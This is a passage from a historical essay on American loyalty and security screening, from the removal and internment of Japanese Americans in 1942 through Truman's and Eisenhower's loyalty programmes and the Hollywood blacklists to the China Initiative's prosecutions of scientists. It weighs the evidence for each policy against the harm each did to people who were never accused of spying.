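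The intelligence agencies did not ask for the mass removal of ethnic Japanese. *Personal Justice Denied* (1982), the report of the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, collects their advice. Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer who had helped to break a Japanese spy ring in southern California, thought that about 3 per cent of the ethnic Japanese, roughly 3,500 people nationwide, might act as saboteurs or spies, and that the authorities could identify them individually. Several intelligence professionals remarked that Japan had mostly used white people as spies, so removing the ethnic Japanese would leave its agents in place. On 3 February 1942 the FBI director, J. Edgar Hoover, told Attorney General Francis Biddle that the demand for mass removal rested mainly on public and political pressure, not on facts.

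General John DeWitt, who commanded the Army on the West Coast, took his view largely from the politicians he consulted there. In his formal recommendation of 14 February he wrote that "the Japanese race is an enemy race" and that birth in America had not diluted its "racial strains". He counted over 112,000 "potential enemies" on the coast and mentioned unspecified "indications" that they were organised. He wrote that the fact that none of them had committed any sabotage was "a disturbing and confirming indication" that they would.

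No evidence could have counted against DeWitt's argument, because he took the absence of sabotage as confirmation and would have taken an act of sabotage the same way. Twenty-five years later, General Yarborough's search for foreign influence on protesters had a milder form of the same flaw.

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wrote in his diary that Japanese American citizens could be removed only by saying frankly that their race made them impossible to trust, and that this would make "a tremendous hole in our constitutional system". He nevertheless raised the matter with Roosevelt by telephone on 11 February, and Roosevelt told him to go ahead. Biddle had told the president on 7 February that he saw no reason for mass removal. He repeated on 17 February that the War Department had no evidence of an imminent attack and the FBI had no evidence of planned sabotage. But he never told Roosevelt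 that the removal would be unconstitutional, and he stopped resisting once he understood that the president had decided.

Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066 on 19 February. It let the Secretary of War and his commanders designate military areas and keep anyone out of them, and did not mention the Japanese. The next day Biddle sent the president a memorandum defending the order's legality.

### The camps and the loyalty questionnaire

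DeWitt first told people of Japanese ancestry to leave the coast and go wherever else they liked. The commission called this policy bizarre from a military standpoint, since people too dangerous to live near an aircraft factory in California would be just as dangerous near one elsewhere. Politicians from interior states objected that their states also had railways and dams to protect. The Army then moved more than 110,000 people, about two-thirds of them citizens, first to assembly centres and then to ten remote camps. Most had to abandon their homes and livelihoods.

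Early in 1943 the War Department decided to raise a combat unit of Nisei, the American-born children of Japanese immigrants, and needed to know who was loyal. The War Relocation Authority (WRA), the civilian agency that ran the camps, wanted to release people to jobs inland. Together they questioned almost every adult in the camps. One question asked whether the person would serve in the armed forces wherever ordered. Another asked whether they would swear unqualified allegiance to the United States and renounce any allegiance to the Japanese emperor.

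Some Nisei thought that question was a trap, because renouncing an allegiance seemed to admit that they had once held it. The law then barred the immigrants themselves, the Issei, from becoming American citizens, so a "yes" might have left them stateless, and the authorities had to reword the question for them. Of about 78,000 people eligible to answer, more than 65,000 pledged allegiance. The WRA moved most of those who would not, often with their families, to a segregated camp at Tule Lake in California. The answers reflected anger and confusion at least as much as loyalty, since the government was asking for allegiance from people it had already locked up.

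The questionnaire also exposed a disagreement about why the government had removed anyone. John McCloy, Stimson's assistant secretary, had always thought officials could tell the loyal from the disloyal but had lacked the time in early 1942, while DeWitt thought nobody could ever tell them apart. If McCloy was right, people who passed the review ought to be able to go home. DeWitt told him that the review was "a sign of weakness and an admission of an original mistake". The commission's *Ending the Exclusion* prints telephone conversations in which DeWitt's aide, Karl Bendetsen, worried more about admitting a mistake than about whether the government had made one. He said he would find it very hard to justify spending 80 million dollars on camps only to release the people in them.

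On 8 April 1943 McCloy wrote to DeWitt that the threat of a Japanese attack was much smaller than it had been. By then he, Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, had concluded that military necessity could not justify excluding loyal people from the coast. That month DeWitt's official report on the removal reached McCloy already printed. It stated that the removal had been necessary because loyalty was impossible to judge, not because time was short. McCloy was furious and had the report rewritten, and DeWitt set out to destroy every copy of the first version.

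The War Department kept its new opinion to itself. When the head of the WRA wrote to ask, in effect, why the exclusion continued, Stimson's reply avoided the question. He did not recommend ending it to the president and cabinet until May 1944, and Roosevelt waited until after the November election. The Army announced the end of exclusion on 17 December 1944, some 18 to 20 months after its leaders had privately stopped believing in the military case. During that time people who passed the review could apply to leave for the interior but could not go home, and most of the people in the camps remained there. The commission thought the department probably feared a political backlash on the West Coast, where newspapers and politicians were campaigning against any return. The delay is the most damaging part of the record for anyone who defends the policy as a military judgement made in a crisis,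 because the officials in charge knew the crisis had passed.

### What the Supreme Court examined

Gordon Hirabayashi, a student in Seattle, broke the curfew that DeWitt had imposed on Japanese Americans and refused to report for removal. A jury convicted him on both counts, but because his sentences ran at the same time, the Supreme Court ruled only on the curfew. In June 1943 it unanimously upheld that conviction. The Court asked whether the military had reasonable grounds to believe the curfew was necessary, and accepted that the authorities might have been unable to separate disloyal people from loyal ones quickly.

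The government offered very little evidence for this. In its brief, it conceded that the record contained no comprehensive account of the facts behind the orders and asked the justices to take "judicial notice" of them, that is, to accept them as common knowledge. These facts included Japanese-language schools, the Shinto religion and dual nationality. The government also suggested that discrimination might have made Japanese Americans disloyal. The justices never saw the first version of DeWitt's report, which contradicted the argument about time.

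Fred Korematsu, a welder in California, had stayed in his district after the Army ordered it cleared. The Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three on 18 December 1944. Justice Hugo Black wrote that racial restrictions deserve "the most rigid scrutiny", but accepted the military's judgement without testing it. He also declined to consider the camps, reasoning that Korematsu's offence was remaining in the area, not escaping from detention.

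By then the Justice Department had reason to distrust DeWitt. The published version of his report claimed that people on shore had been signalling to Japanese submarines, but the Federal Communications Commission investigated and found no evidence for this. The department's lawyers avoided relying on the report for the facts, but they did not tell the Court plainly that it was wrong. Justice Robert Jackson, who as Attorney General had objected to the word "subversive", dissented. He doubted that judges could assess military orders, but thought that courts should not rule such orders constitutional, because the principle would then lie about "like a loaded weapon" for later officials to pick up.

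On the same day the Court decided the case of Mitsuye Endo, a California state employee whom the government admitted to be loyal. She had asked for release in July 1942 and had refused an offer to leave the camp for the interior because leaving might have ended her case. All nine justices agreed that the WRA could not hold her, because neither the executive order nor the related statute mentioned detaining loyal citizens. They therefore did not decide whether the Constitution allowed such detention. The government had learned of the ruling in advance and announced the end of the exclusion a day earlier.

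In the three cases, the Court ruled on a curfew, an order to leave and one loyal woman's detention. It never decided whether the Constitution allowed the government to imprison a whole group because of its ancestry, and it never examined the facts behind the government's claim that this was necessary.

### Testing "military necessity"

Hawaii is the closest thing to an experiment. Japan had already attacked it, and nearly 158,000 people of Japanese ancestry lived there, more than 35 per cent of the population. By DeWitt's logic, removal was most urgent there, yet the authorities detained fewer than 2,000 of these residents during the war, about 1 per cent.

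In Washington, the Navy Secretary, Frank Knox, asked for the removal of all Japanese aliens from Oahu, and Army planners discussed moving about 100,000 people. General Delos Emmons, the commander in Hawaii, replied that this was impractical because over 90 per cent of the carpenters and nearly all the transport workers were of Japanese ancestry, and he needed them to rebuild the defences. He kept raising such problems until the pressure faded. Emmons later succeeded DeWitt on the West Coast, where he suggested excluding only people who were actually or potentially dangerous.

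Hawaii avoided mass removal but lived under martial law, which the governor declared on the day of the attack. The Army fingerprinted civilians over six, censored mail and telephone calls, imposed a curfew, and tried civilians in military courts without juries. Habeas corpus remained suspended until October 1944. In 1946 the Supreme Court ruled that the military trials had been illegal, as the Judiciary History Center's *Martial Law in Hawaii* explains. A defender of DeWitt could argue with some force that Hawaii managed without mass removal because it had martial law, which the mainland would not have tolerated. But nobody in 1942 presented the camps as an alternative to martial law, and most of the rules in Hawaii applied to everybody, though the Army had extra ones for enemy aliens. The comparison also suggests that much depended on which general was in charge, and on whether local people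 and their economy could spare those the Army proposed to remove.

The Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, whose members included a former Supreme Court justice, concluded that military necessity had not justified the executive order. It attributed the removal to "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". Its critics included McCloy and Bendetsen, who had carried the policy out. Stimson had argued in his memoirs that raids on the coast seemed probable in early 1942 and that hostility there endangered Japanese Americans' lives. Attackers did kill five of them between Pearl Harbor and mid-February. But in 1943 McCloy himself had told DeWitt that public order was a job for the civil authorities.

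David Lowman, a former NSA official, raised a more serious objection. The commission had not considered MAGIC, the intelligence American codebreakers had gathered by reading Japan's diplomatic cables. Some cables from 1941 reported that Japanese consulates were seeking informants among residents of Japanese descent, including second-generation workers in aircraft factories. Lowman argued that Roosevelt and Stimson had acted on this secret intelligence and could not say so at the time. The commission's staff replied in an addendum that the cables showed ordinary espionage, which also used people of other backgrounds, and no plan for mass sabotage.

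The cables weaken any claim that there was nothing to fear, but they do not explain the policy well. Stimson had access to them, yet in his private diary he wrote about racial characteristics. Ringle, who had broken into a Japanese consulate and knew its spies better than almost anyone, opposed mass action. Evidence of some informants in aircraft factories was a reason to investigate people in those factories, not to move grandparents and schoolchildren from farms. Law & Liberty's *Lessons from the WW II Japanese Relocation* warns that revulsion at the policy may lead Americans to the wrong conclusions about terrorism and immigration today. That is a fair warning about analogies, but it does not support DeWitt's case.

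### Britain and Canada

Britain was in far more danger of invasion than California was. In the first months of the war, its tribunals examined about 73,000 Germans and Austrians and interned fewer than 600. After Germany overran France and the Low Countries in the spring of 1940, the government stopped relying on these case-by-case reviews and interned about 27,000 people, including Italians and thousands of Jewish refugees whom the tribunals had cleared. It shipped more than 7,000 overseas. In July a German submarine sank one of the ships, the *Arandora Star*, and hundreds of internees drowned. Members of Parliament attacked the policy that month, releases began soon afterwards, and the government had freed most of the internees within about a year.

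Britain also detained fewer than 2,000 people, chiefly British fascists, without charge under a wartime regulation. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled in 1941 that judges could not demand the Home Secretary's reasons, so British courts were no more willing to challenge detention than American ones. The policy towards refugees changed faster because Parliament debated it openly, and probably because the refugees were obviously Hitler's enemies.

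Canada came closer to the American pattern and in some ways went further. It removed about 22,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them citizens, from the coast of British Columbia, although senior Army and police officers had seen no need for it. The government then sold their property without their consent. According to *A Global Story* (Van Harmelen, 2024), the two countries' policies diverged towards the end of the war, when the US Army let people return to the coast while Canada kept them out of British Columbia until 1949 and carried out mass deportations. About 4,000 went to Japan, many of them born in Canada. The exclusion lasted more than three years after Japan's surrender, when it could no longer be justified on military grounds.

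### The FBI's detention lists

The FBI drew the lists it used in December 1941 from a larger one, the Custodial Detention List. Hoover had begun it in 1939 to identify people to arrest in an emergency, and it included citizens, whom the law on enemy aliens did not cover. Biddle reviewed it in July 1943 and ordered the bureau to stop using it. He wrote that the evidence was inadequate, the standards were defective, and nobody could sensibly judge how dangerous a person was without regard to time and circumstances.

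Hoover kept the list but told his agents to call it the Security Index and never to mention it to anyone outside the bureau except military intelligence. The Church Committee, which uncovered the exchange three decades later, found that Biddle apparently never learned of this. Biddle's objection to the list, which held a few thousand cards, would have applied just as well to DeWitt's reasoning, but 17 months earlier Biddle had given way on the removal of 110,000 people.

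After the war Biddle's successors accepted the index, and the rival changed from Germany and Japan to the Soviet Union. In 1948 the Justice Department prepared a secret plan for arrests in a crisis, known as the Portfolio, without telling Congress. The president would suspend habeas corpus, and the Attorney General would sign a master warrant with the list of names attached. Boards that did not have to follow the rules of evidence would hear the prisoners' cases afterwards.

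Congress then passed its own detention plan, the Emergency Detention Act, as part of the Internal Security Act of 1950. It let the president declare an emergency if an enemy invaded, Congress declared war, or a rebellion broke out in support of a foreign enemy. The Attorney General could then detain anyone he had reasonable ground to believe would "probably" commit espionage or sabotage. Detainees would have a hearing, a review board and an appeal to the courts. Truman vetoed the whole bill, and Congress overrode him. One of his objections was that the detention provisions would not work without a suspension of habeas corpus, which his own Justice Department's secret plan already included.

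The Act allowed detention based on a prediction of what someone would do, but the FBI still disliked it because its standards were narrower than the bureau's and it let judges review detentions. In 1952 the Attorney General assured Hoover that in an emergency the department would ignore the Act, follow the Portfolio and use the FBI's criteria. The Church Committee found that the Security Index held at least 26,000 names at one point. The bureau also kept a reserve list of people who might influence others in a crisis, such as teachers, writers, lawyers and union organisers.

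No president ever declared the emergency, and nobody went to prison under the Act before Congress repealed it in 1971. The government did prepare six camps in the early 1950s, including Tule Lake.

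## Testing loyalty: government employees, film-makers and scientists

The FBI compiled its detention lists for an emergency that never came, but loyalty screening did not require one, so it affected far more people. In 1943 the government gave a crude loyalty test to Japanese Americans it had already locked up. In 1947 it began checking the associations of every civilian employee, and private employers soon ran their own checks.

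### Volunteers and raids, 1917 to 1920

American officials had first tested loyalty on a large scale during the First World War. On 7 April 1917, the day after Congress declared war, President Woodrow Wilson signed a confidential order letting department heads remove employees whose sympathies or remarks made them a risk. In June Congress passed the Espionage Act. Most of it dealt with spying, but one clause punished anyone who tried to cause disloyalty in the armed forces or obstruct recruitment. An amendment in 1918 also punished abusive language about the government, the flag or the uniform. Prosecutors charged some 2,000 people under the act and its amendment and convicted about half, hardly any of them for spying. Eugene Debs, who had won about 900,000 votes as the Socialist candidate for president in 1912, received a ten-year sentence for an antiwar speech. The Supreme Court upheld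 his conviction unanimously.

The Justice Department had only a few hundred investigators, so it accepted help from the American Protective League, a volunteer group founded by a Chicago advertising executive. The League had about 250,000 members at its peak. They carried badges, reported their neighbours' remarks and investigated the loyalty of applicants for government jobs, but as far as historians can tell, they never caught a German spy. In September 1918 League members joined soldiers and police in stopping men on the streets of New York, and over three days they held tens of thousands who could not show draft papers. Most had broken no law. The Attorney General conceded that the volunteers had made arrests against his instructions.

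Fear then shifted from Germany to Bolshevik Russia. In June 1919 anarchists bombed the homes of several officials, including the new Attorney General, A. Mitchell Palmer. He put the 24-year-old J. Edgar Hoover in charge of a division that built a card index of radicals. Immigration law allowed the government to deport foreigners for belonging to an organisation that advocated violent revolution, without proving that they had done anything else. On 2 January 1920 agents raided meeting halls and homes in more than 30 cities and arrested thousands of people, many without warrants. Louis Post, the acting Secretary of Labor, had the final say on deportations. He read the files and cancelled well over a thousand warrants, often because the person had not knowingly joined anything. The government deported fewer than 600 people, and the raids did not lead to the bombers.

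### How Truman's programme worked

In 1947 the United States government again treated membership as evidence of a person's intentions, this time against citizens. Congress had already barred from federal jobs, in 1939, anyone who advocated overthrowing the constitutional form of government. After the war several advisers, including Attorney General Tom Clark, urged Harry Truman to go further. According to the Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program*, he was reluctant at first and feared that a loyalty programme could turn into a "witch hunt". But in November 1946 the Republicans won control of Congress for the first time since 1931, and that month he appointed a commission to study the question. He signed Executive Order 9835, which set up the programme, on 21 March 1947, nine days after asking Congress for money to help Greece and Turkey resist communism.

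Under *Executive Order 9835* (1947), reproduced in full by Teaching American History, every department first sent the FBI the names of its employees, and the bureau compared them with its files. For new recruits, investigators also had to consult military intelligence, local police, schools, former employers and the files of the House Un-American Activities Committee (HUAC), a congressional committee that collected allegations of communist sympathies.

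If a check turned up anything "derogatory" about an applicant, a full investigation followed. For existing employees, the head of the department decided how much further to look. A suspect employee then went before a loyalty board of at least three officials from the same department. The employee could bring a lawyer and call witnesses, and received written notice of the charges, though it had to be only as specific as "security considerations" allowed. The employee could appeal to the head of the department and then to a central Loyalty Review Board, which could only advise. The department could suspend the employee at any point.

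On paper this was more than the Japanese Americans had received, and the order promised employees protection from "unfounded accusations". The order's weakest point was that the FBI could withhold the names of its confidential informants, even from the department judging the case, provided it gave enough information about them for officials to weigh what they had said. Dorothy Bailey, who trained staff at the federal employment service, lost her job because unnamed people had told the FBI that she was a communist. She denied it under oath and produced dozens of supporting statements. Nobody testified against her, and the Review Board's chairman admitted at her hearing that he did not know who her accusers were. In 1951 the Supreme Court split equally on her case, which left the dismissal in place.

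The order also told the Attorney General to name organisations that were "totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive". Boards could count membership of such a group, or even "sympathetic association" with it, against an employee. The organisations had no right to a hearing before the Attorney General listed them. The government published the list, which eventually held nearly 300 names, and private employers and local authorities began to use it too. On the day it let Bailey's dismissal stand, the Supreme Court criticised the way the government compiled the list but did not stop its use. The order also required a central index of everyone whose loyalty any department had investigated since September 1939, and employees stayed in it even after a board cleared them.

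### From reasonable grounds to reasonable doubt

Under the 1947 order, a department could dismiss someone only if the evidence as a whole gave "reasonable grounds" for believing that the person was disloyal. Truman changed the test in the spring of 1951, under pressure from critics who thought the programme too lenient. From then on, "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved" was enough.

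This reversed the burden of proof. Suppose an employee had once given money to a relief fund that later appeared on the Attorney General's list. Under the old test, the board had to decide whether the gift gave it reason to believe that she was disloyal, and usually it would not. Under the new test, the gift only had to raise a reasonable doubt about her loyalty, and she had to remove that doubt. This was very hard, since no document can prove that someone lacks a sympathy. A reasonable doubt, which would acquit a defendant in a criminal trial, was now grounds for dismissing an employee. West Germany's 1972 decree on civil servants also let officials reject applicants because of doubts about their loyalty.

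The case of John Stewart Service shows the effect of the change to a "reasonable doubt" standard. Service was a diplomat who had reported from China during the war and criticised America's ally Chiang Kai-shek. The State Department's own board cleared him repeatedly, but in December 1951 the Loyalty Review Board found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty, and the Secretary of State dismissed him. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the Secretary had broken his department's own regulations. Kutler (1986), in *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)*, calls this ruling the turning point in the courts' response to the purges. In 1959 the Court held that the government could not take away an engineer's security clearance based on statements from people he had no chance to question, unless Congress or the president had clearly authorised it to. Both rulings rested on regulations and statutes,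 and the justices avoided deciding whether the Constitution allowed loyalty screening at all.

By then President Dwight Eisenhower had replaced Truman's programme, which he thought had been complacent about "security risks", people who might be loyal but could not keep a secret. His Executive Order 10450 of April 1953 required every department to make sure that employing each person was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". The facts relevant to that decision now included heavy drinking, drug addiction, dishonesty and "sexual perversion", which officials took to mean homosexuality. Departments could suspend people immediately without pay.

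The official reason for removing gay employees was that foreign agents could blackmail them. A Senate inquiry in 1950 relied heavily on one example, an Austrian intelligence officer who had spied for Russia before the First World War. The argument had some merit, but the policy made the danger worse, because employees who would lose their jobs if exposed had much more to hide. Historians estimate that thousands of gay men and lesbians lost federal jobs in these years. Truman had justified the programme as a defence against Soviet infiltration, but it now covered the private lives of people nobody suspected of Soviet ties.

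### Counting the people who lost their jobs

According to the most widely quoted figures, the government screened more than five million people under the two programmes between 1947 and 1956, dismissed about 2,700 and accepted the resignations of about 12,000 more. Other accounts put dismissals at only 300 to 400. Both figures can be roughly right, because they count different things.

The low figures come from the Truman years and count only people whom the boards formally removed as disloyal. They leave out people whom departments dismissed under separate wartime and postwar laws that allowed summary removal, because Truman's order did not apply to them. The high figures include the first years of Eisenhower's programme, when a department could dismiss a loyal employee for drinking. It is unclear how much of the gap each difference explains. Politicians made the confusion worse. In January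 1954 Eisenhower told Congress that more than 2,200 employees had left under the new programme. It later emerged that many had left for ordinary reasons or had never known they were under suspicion.

The government had little more than two million civilian employees in 1947, but the figure of five million also includes applicants and the people who replaced those who left. The government dismissed about one person for every 1,850 it screened, and about one in 420 resigned. Nobody knows how many resigned because of the inquiry. Some of those who left were probably communists who expected to be dismissed, but Kutler thinks that many undoubtedly left to avoid the stigma of fighting the charges, however flimsy. Resigning was often the sensible choice for an employee who faced suspension without pay and anonymous accusers.

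### Soviet espionage and what screening caught

There were spies to find, although critics of the loyalty programmes sometimes wrote as if there had been none. In September 1945 a cipher clerk left the Soviet embassy in Ottawa with documents that exposed an espionage ring. Two months later Elizabeth Bentley, an American who had carried messages for Soviet intelligence, told the FBI about dozens of sources, many of them in government departments.

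The best evidence of Soviet spying came from encrypted telegrams between Moscow and Soviet missions abroad, which the US Army began trying to decode in 1943 in a project later code-named Venona. The Soviet system would have been unbreakable if each page of its key had been used for only one message, but Soviet clerks had issued some pages twice. American codebreakers used the duplicates to read parts of about 3,000 messages, mostly from the 1940s. At the end of 1946 they found one that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. The messages led investigators to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had given the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design, and to Julius Rosenberg, who ran a spy ring of engineers. The government published the messages in 1995. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr counted 349 people in the United States who appear in them as having a covert relationship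 with Soviet intelligence, and identified fewer than half by name.

Venona strengthens the case for screening, because many of the Americans who spied for Moscow were communists and Soviet officers used the party to find them. It was therefore reasonable for an official to treat secret party membership as relevant to a job in the atomic programme. But the Communist Party had perhaps 75,000 members after the war, so even if all 349 people who appear in the messages as spies had belonged to it, they would have made up less than 1 per cent of its members. The true share may be several times higher, because the codebreakers read only a fraction of the traffic, but it would still be small. Past membership of an organisation on the Attorney General's list was even weaker evidence of spying.

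The programmes also started late. Moscow learned of Bentley's defection within weeks and told its officers to break off contact with most of their American sources. By the time Truman signed his order, many of the spies Bentley had named had already left the government.

There is little sign that screening caught any remaining spies. Judith Coplon, who could read FBI reports on foreign agents in her job at the Justice Department, kept that job through the first two years of the loyalty programme. The FBI identified her from a Venona message, followed her and arrested her in 1949 as she met a Soviet official. Two juries convicted her, but appeal courts overturned the verdicts, partly because agents had arrested her without a warrant and tapped her telephone. William Weisband, a Russian linguist, told the Soviet Union about Venona while working alongside the codebreakers. Investigators found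 him in 1950 through another Soviet agent. The government never charged him with espionage because a trial would have required it to discuss Venona. In 1954 the Civil Service Commission, which oversaw federal employment, acknowledged that its inquiries had not uncovered any communists or fellow travellers.

Screening may have deterred spies from applying, which was arguably its main purpose, though nobody can count them. The 12,000 resignations may also include a few agents. But the same rule would have deterred many more innocent people who had an old subscription or a relative that looked suspicious. This is almost unavoidable when spies are rare. Suppose that 100 spies worked among two million employees, and that a check flagged all of them and only 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 20,000 innocent people, or 200 for every spy, and the loyalty boards had nothing nearly that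 accurate.

Venona's analysts identified sources from messages that Soviet officers had sent to Moscow, while the loyalty boards searched the whole workforce for opinions that a spy might hold. Because Venona had to stay secret, prosecutors could not show its messages to a jury, and some real spies went free. Meanwhile, people with no connection to espionage had to answer for the petitions they had signed.

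### Federal employees whom nobody accused

Dismissals were only the most visible harm. Late in 1951 the social psychologists Jahoda and Cook (1952), in *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought*, began studying how the programmes affected people who kept their jobs, using long interviews with 70 federal employees of professional rank in Washington and 15 university teachers. Each interview began with an imaginary case in which a colleague whom the employee knew to be loyal was worried because a friendly neighbour had been accused of communism. The interviewers asked whether the colleague should take a job elsewhere, go straight to the loyalty board, or wait. They then asked whether the employee would follow the same advice, and the gap between the two answers often led to the most revealing part of the conversation.

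Most of the employees thought that some kind of security check was necessary, but many had changed their habits. One had burned his early copies of *New Masses*, a left-wing magazine, when he moved house. Several thought it safer to buy *The Nation*, a liberal weekly, at a news-stand than to appear on its list of subscribers. Another took an earlier bus to work because the regular passengers on his old one talked about politics. One said that his colleagues had argued freely a year or two before about whether communist China should join the United Nations, but that he would not now believe his ears if someone walked into his office and supported it. People also avoided discussing religion and equal rights for Black Americans, which had nothing to do with Soviet espionage.

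The interviewees also did not distinguish the official loyalty programme from the wider campaign against communists. When asked about federal procedures, they talked about Senator Joseph McCarthy of Wisconsin, who had become famous in 1950 by claiming to have a list of communists in the State Department. They also mentioned blacklists in broadcasting and a man in a small town whose employer had asked him to resign because his wife had attended a peace meeting. Truman's order gave employees protections that McCarthy did not, but this made little difference to people who felt threatened by both. One official accepted that investigations were necessary and thought they made McCarthy "psychologically inevitable".

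Jahoda and Cook called their work exploratory and warned that the sample was not representative. They found people through personal introductions and had no interviews from before 1947 for comparison. The sample may overstate the fear, because people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, or understate it, because the most frightened probably refused. Two people declined because they were unsure whether a federal employee ought to take part, and two more hesitated because they suspected that the interviewer worked for the FBI. The interviews show that some loyal and fairly senior officials censored themselves, including some who approved of the programme, but not how common this was.

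### Hollywood

The data on film are better, because credits record who worked on every production. HUAC summoned 41 witnesses from the industry in 1947. Ten writers, directors and producers refused to answer its questions, went to prison for contempt of Congress and lost their jobs. In June 1950 three former FBI agents published *Red Channels*, a pamphlet that named 151 people in broadcasting as communists or sympathisers. HUAC resumed its hearings in 1951 and pressed witnesses to clear themselves by naming others. They named 324 people. A veterans' organisation and a Catholic magazine also published lists. Unlike the volunteers of 1917, who worked for the Justice Department, most of these list-makers did not work for the government, and no law barred studios from hiring the people they named.

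Tan and Wang (2024), in *McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression*, studied why 130 actors, 119 writers and 24 directors had been accused by these sources. Successful actors were more likely to be accused, as were people who had worked on left-leaning films, especially writers. Only past opposition to HUAC, such as signing an advertisement against it, raised the risk in all three professions, by 27 to 32 percentage points. Some of the accused may well have been communists, but the pattern suggests that accusers treated criticism of the investigators as itself evidence of disloyalty.

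To measure the damage, the two economists used a method known as difference-in-differences. A simple comparison of an actor's work before and after an accusation would mislead, because television was expanding fast and actors in general were appearing in many more productions. The method therefore needs a second group that went through the same changes without the accusation. Writing A for the average number of titles among accused actors and C for the average in the comparison group, the estimated effect is:

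(A after − A before) − (C after − C before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that accused actors went from 1.0 title a year to 0.8, while similar actors who were not accused went from 1.0 to 1.8. The accused actors lost 0.2 titles a year and the others gained 0.8, so the estimated effect of the accusation is −0.2 − 0.8 = −1.0, a loss of one title a year. This estimate is reliable only if both groups' titles per year would have changed by the same amount without the accusations.

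Tan and Wang compared 119 accused actors with 953 actors who had appeared with them before 1950, matched by age, gender, number of credits, Academy Award nominations and other work in the industry. The two groups' careers were similar for the 20 years before 1950 and then diverged. From 1950 to 1954, accused actors appeared in about one fewer title a year than they otherwise would have. The gap was 2.15 titles by 1954, while the average actor in the sample had 1.45 titles a year. It had closed by about 1957, though it lasted longer for women and for those who had not cooperated with HUAC. Friendly witnesses, who confessed and named others, had largely recovered after a year.

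The accusations therefore appear to have caused the loss of work, and other checks support this. The accused lost work in American productions but not in foreign ones, and nearly all of the loss was in television, where advertisers wanted no controversy. Audiences do not seem to have driven the loss, since films featuring the accused that came out around the time of the accusations earned as much as others. However, that comparison covers only cinema, not television, where sponsors were the most nervous. Sponsors and studios were probably reacting to the fear of a boycott that mostly did not happen.

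The accusations also affected people whom no one had named, by changing which films studios made. Tan and Wang used software that estimates how similar words are in meaning to compare each film's subjects with those of films known to be progressive or conservative. By this measure, American films became sharply more conservative in the 1950s. As films changed, counties with more cinemas per person moved further towards the Republicans in presidential elections. The effect came mainly from films about communists inside the United States, and much less from films about the Soviet threat abroad.

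The voting result is less certain than the result about careers. Counties with many cinemas differed from others in ways that could also have increased their support for Eisenhower, a popular general who won in 1952 and 1956. The economists allowed for many such differences and found no similar effect in elections 20 years earlier, but they call the evidence suggestive. The change in the films is clearer, though it happened alongside the rest of the Cold War, and there is no comparison group for a whole industry.

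### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 to stop the Chinese government from stealing American technology and trade secrets. Unlike people brought before the loyalty boards, defendants were prosecuted in criminal courts, where they could see the evidence and a jury could acquit them. But investigators often started with a person's connections to China, as the boards had started with connections to listed organisations.

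The threat was real this time as well. In 2021 a jury in Ohio convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet-engine technology from an American manufacturer. But many other cases had little to do with spying. Scientists who apply for federal grants must disclose their foreign posts and funding, and prosecutors treated omissions as fraud or false statements. John C. Yang, a civil rights lawyer, told a House committee that in 2020 the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division told all 94 US attorneys' districts to bring cases of Chinese espionage or economic theft (Yang, 2026, *Testimony of John C. Yang*). He pointed out that the department had no apparent reason to think such crimes were taking place in every district. Prosecutors who were expected to bring a case but could not find a spy would be tempted to charge a scientist over an incomplete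 form.

In 2021 MIT Technology Review examined 77 of the Initiative's cases and found that only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, though some of the rest lived in China, where American courts could not try them. Almost 90 per cent of the defendants were of Asian descent. Yang exaggerates when he calls the great majority of the other 58 cases paperwork offences, because they also included hacking, smuggling and illegal exports, but he is right that the Initiative's focus moved towards academics.

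Two professors' cases did the most to discredit the Initiative. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, was the first academic to stand trial under it. Prosecutors charged that he had hidden a post at a Chinese university from NASA, which by law may not fund joint work with China. The trial ended without a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to deceive the agency. Introducing The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*, the host recalled that the case had been criticized for false evidence and for seizing documents without a warrant. Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent 371 days under charges of grant fraud before prosecutors dropped them in January 2022. Chen told reporters, "I will never be the same Gang Chen again."

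Similar cases predate the Initiative. In 2014 agents arrested Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist who had sent public information to a former classmate in China. One charge was that she had lied about when she last saw him, because she had said 2011 instead of 2012. Prosecutors dropped the case, but her department still tried to dismiss her. In 2015 prosecutors charged Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia, over emails to colleagues in China that they thought described a secret device. They withdrew the charges after other physicists explained that the emails did not describe it. Xi later sued the government, alleging that the FBI had used its foreign intelligence powers to intercept his communications.

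Andrew Kim, a lawyer, looked for bias in prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to 2020. MIT Technology Review reported his finding that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged and significantly less likely to be convicted. If prosecutors demanded equally strong evidence against everyone, convictions should follow about equally often, even if the higher charging rate only reflected how much spying China does. Defendants who stayed in China could distort the comparison, but they would not explain another of Kim's findings, which Yang quotes. Defendants of Asian descent were twice as likely as others to be acquitted, have every charge dropped, or plead guilty only to a false statement and receive probation.

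### Effects on scientists

Surveys found widespread fear among scientists of Chinese descent. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 of them at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Some 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for them. The team recruited partly through an organisation that campaigned against the Initiative, so its sample probably overrepresents worried people. Even so, the 45 per cent figure is remarkable, because the government had brought research cases against only a few dozen people and was funding these scientists to do work it wanted.

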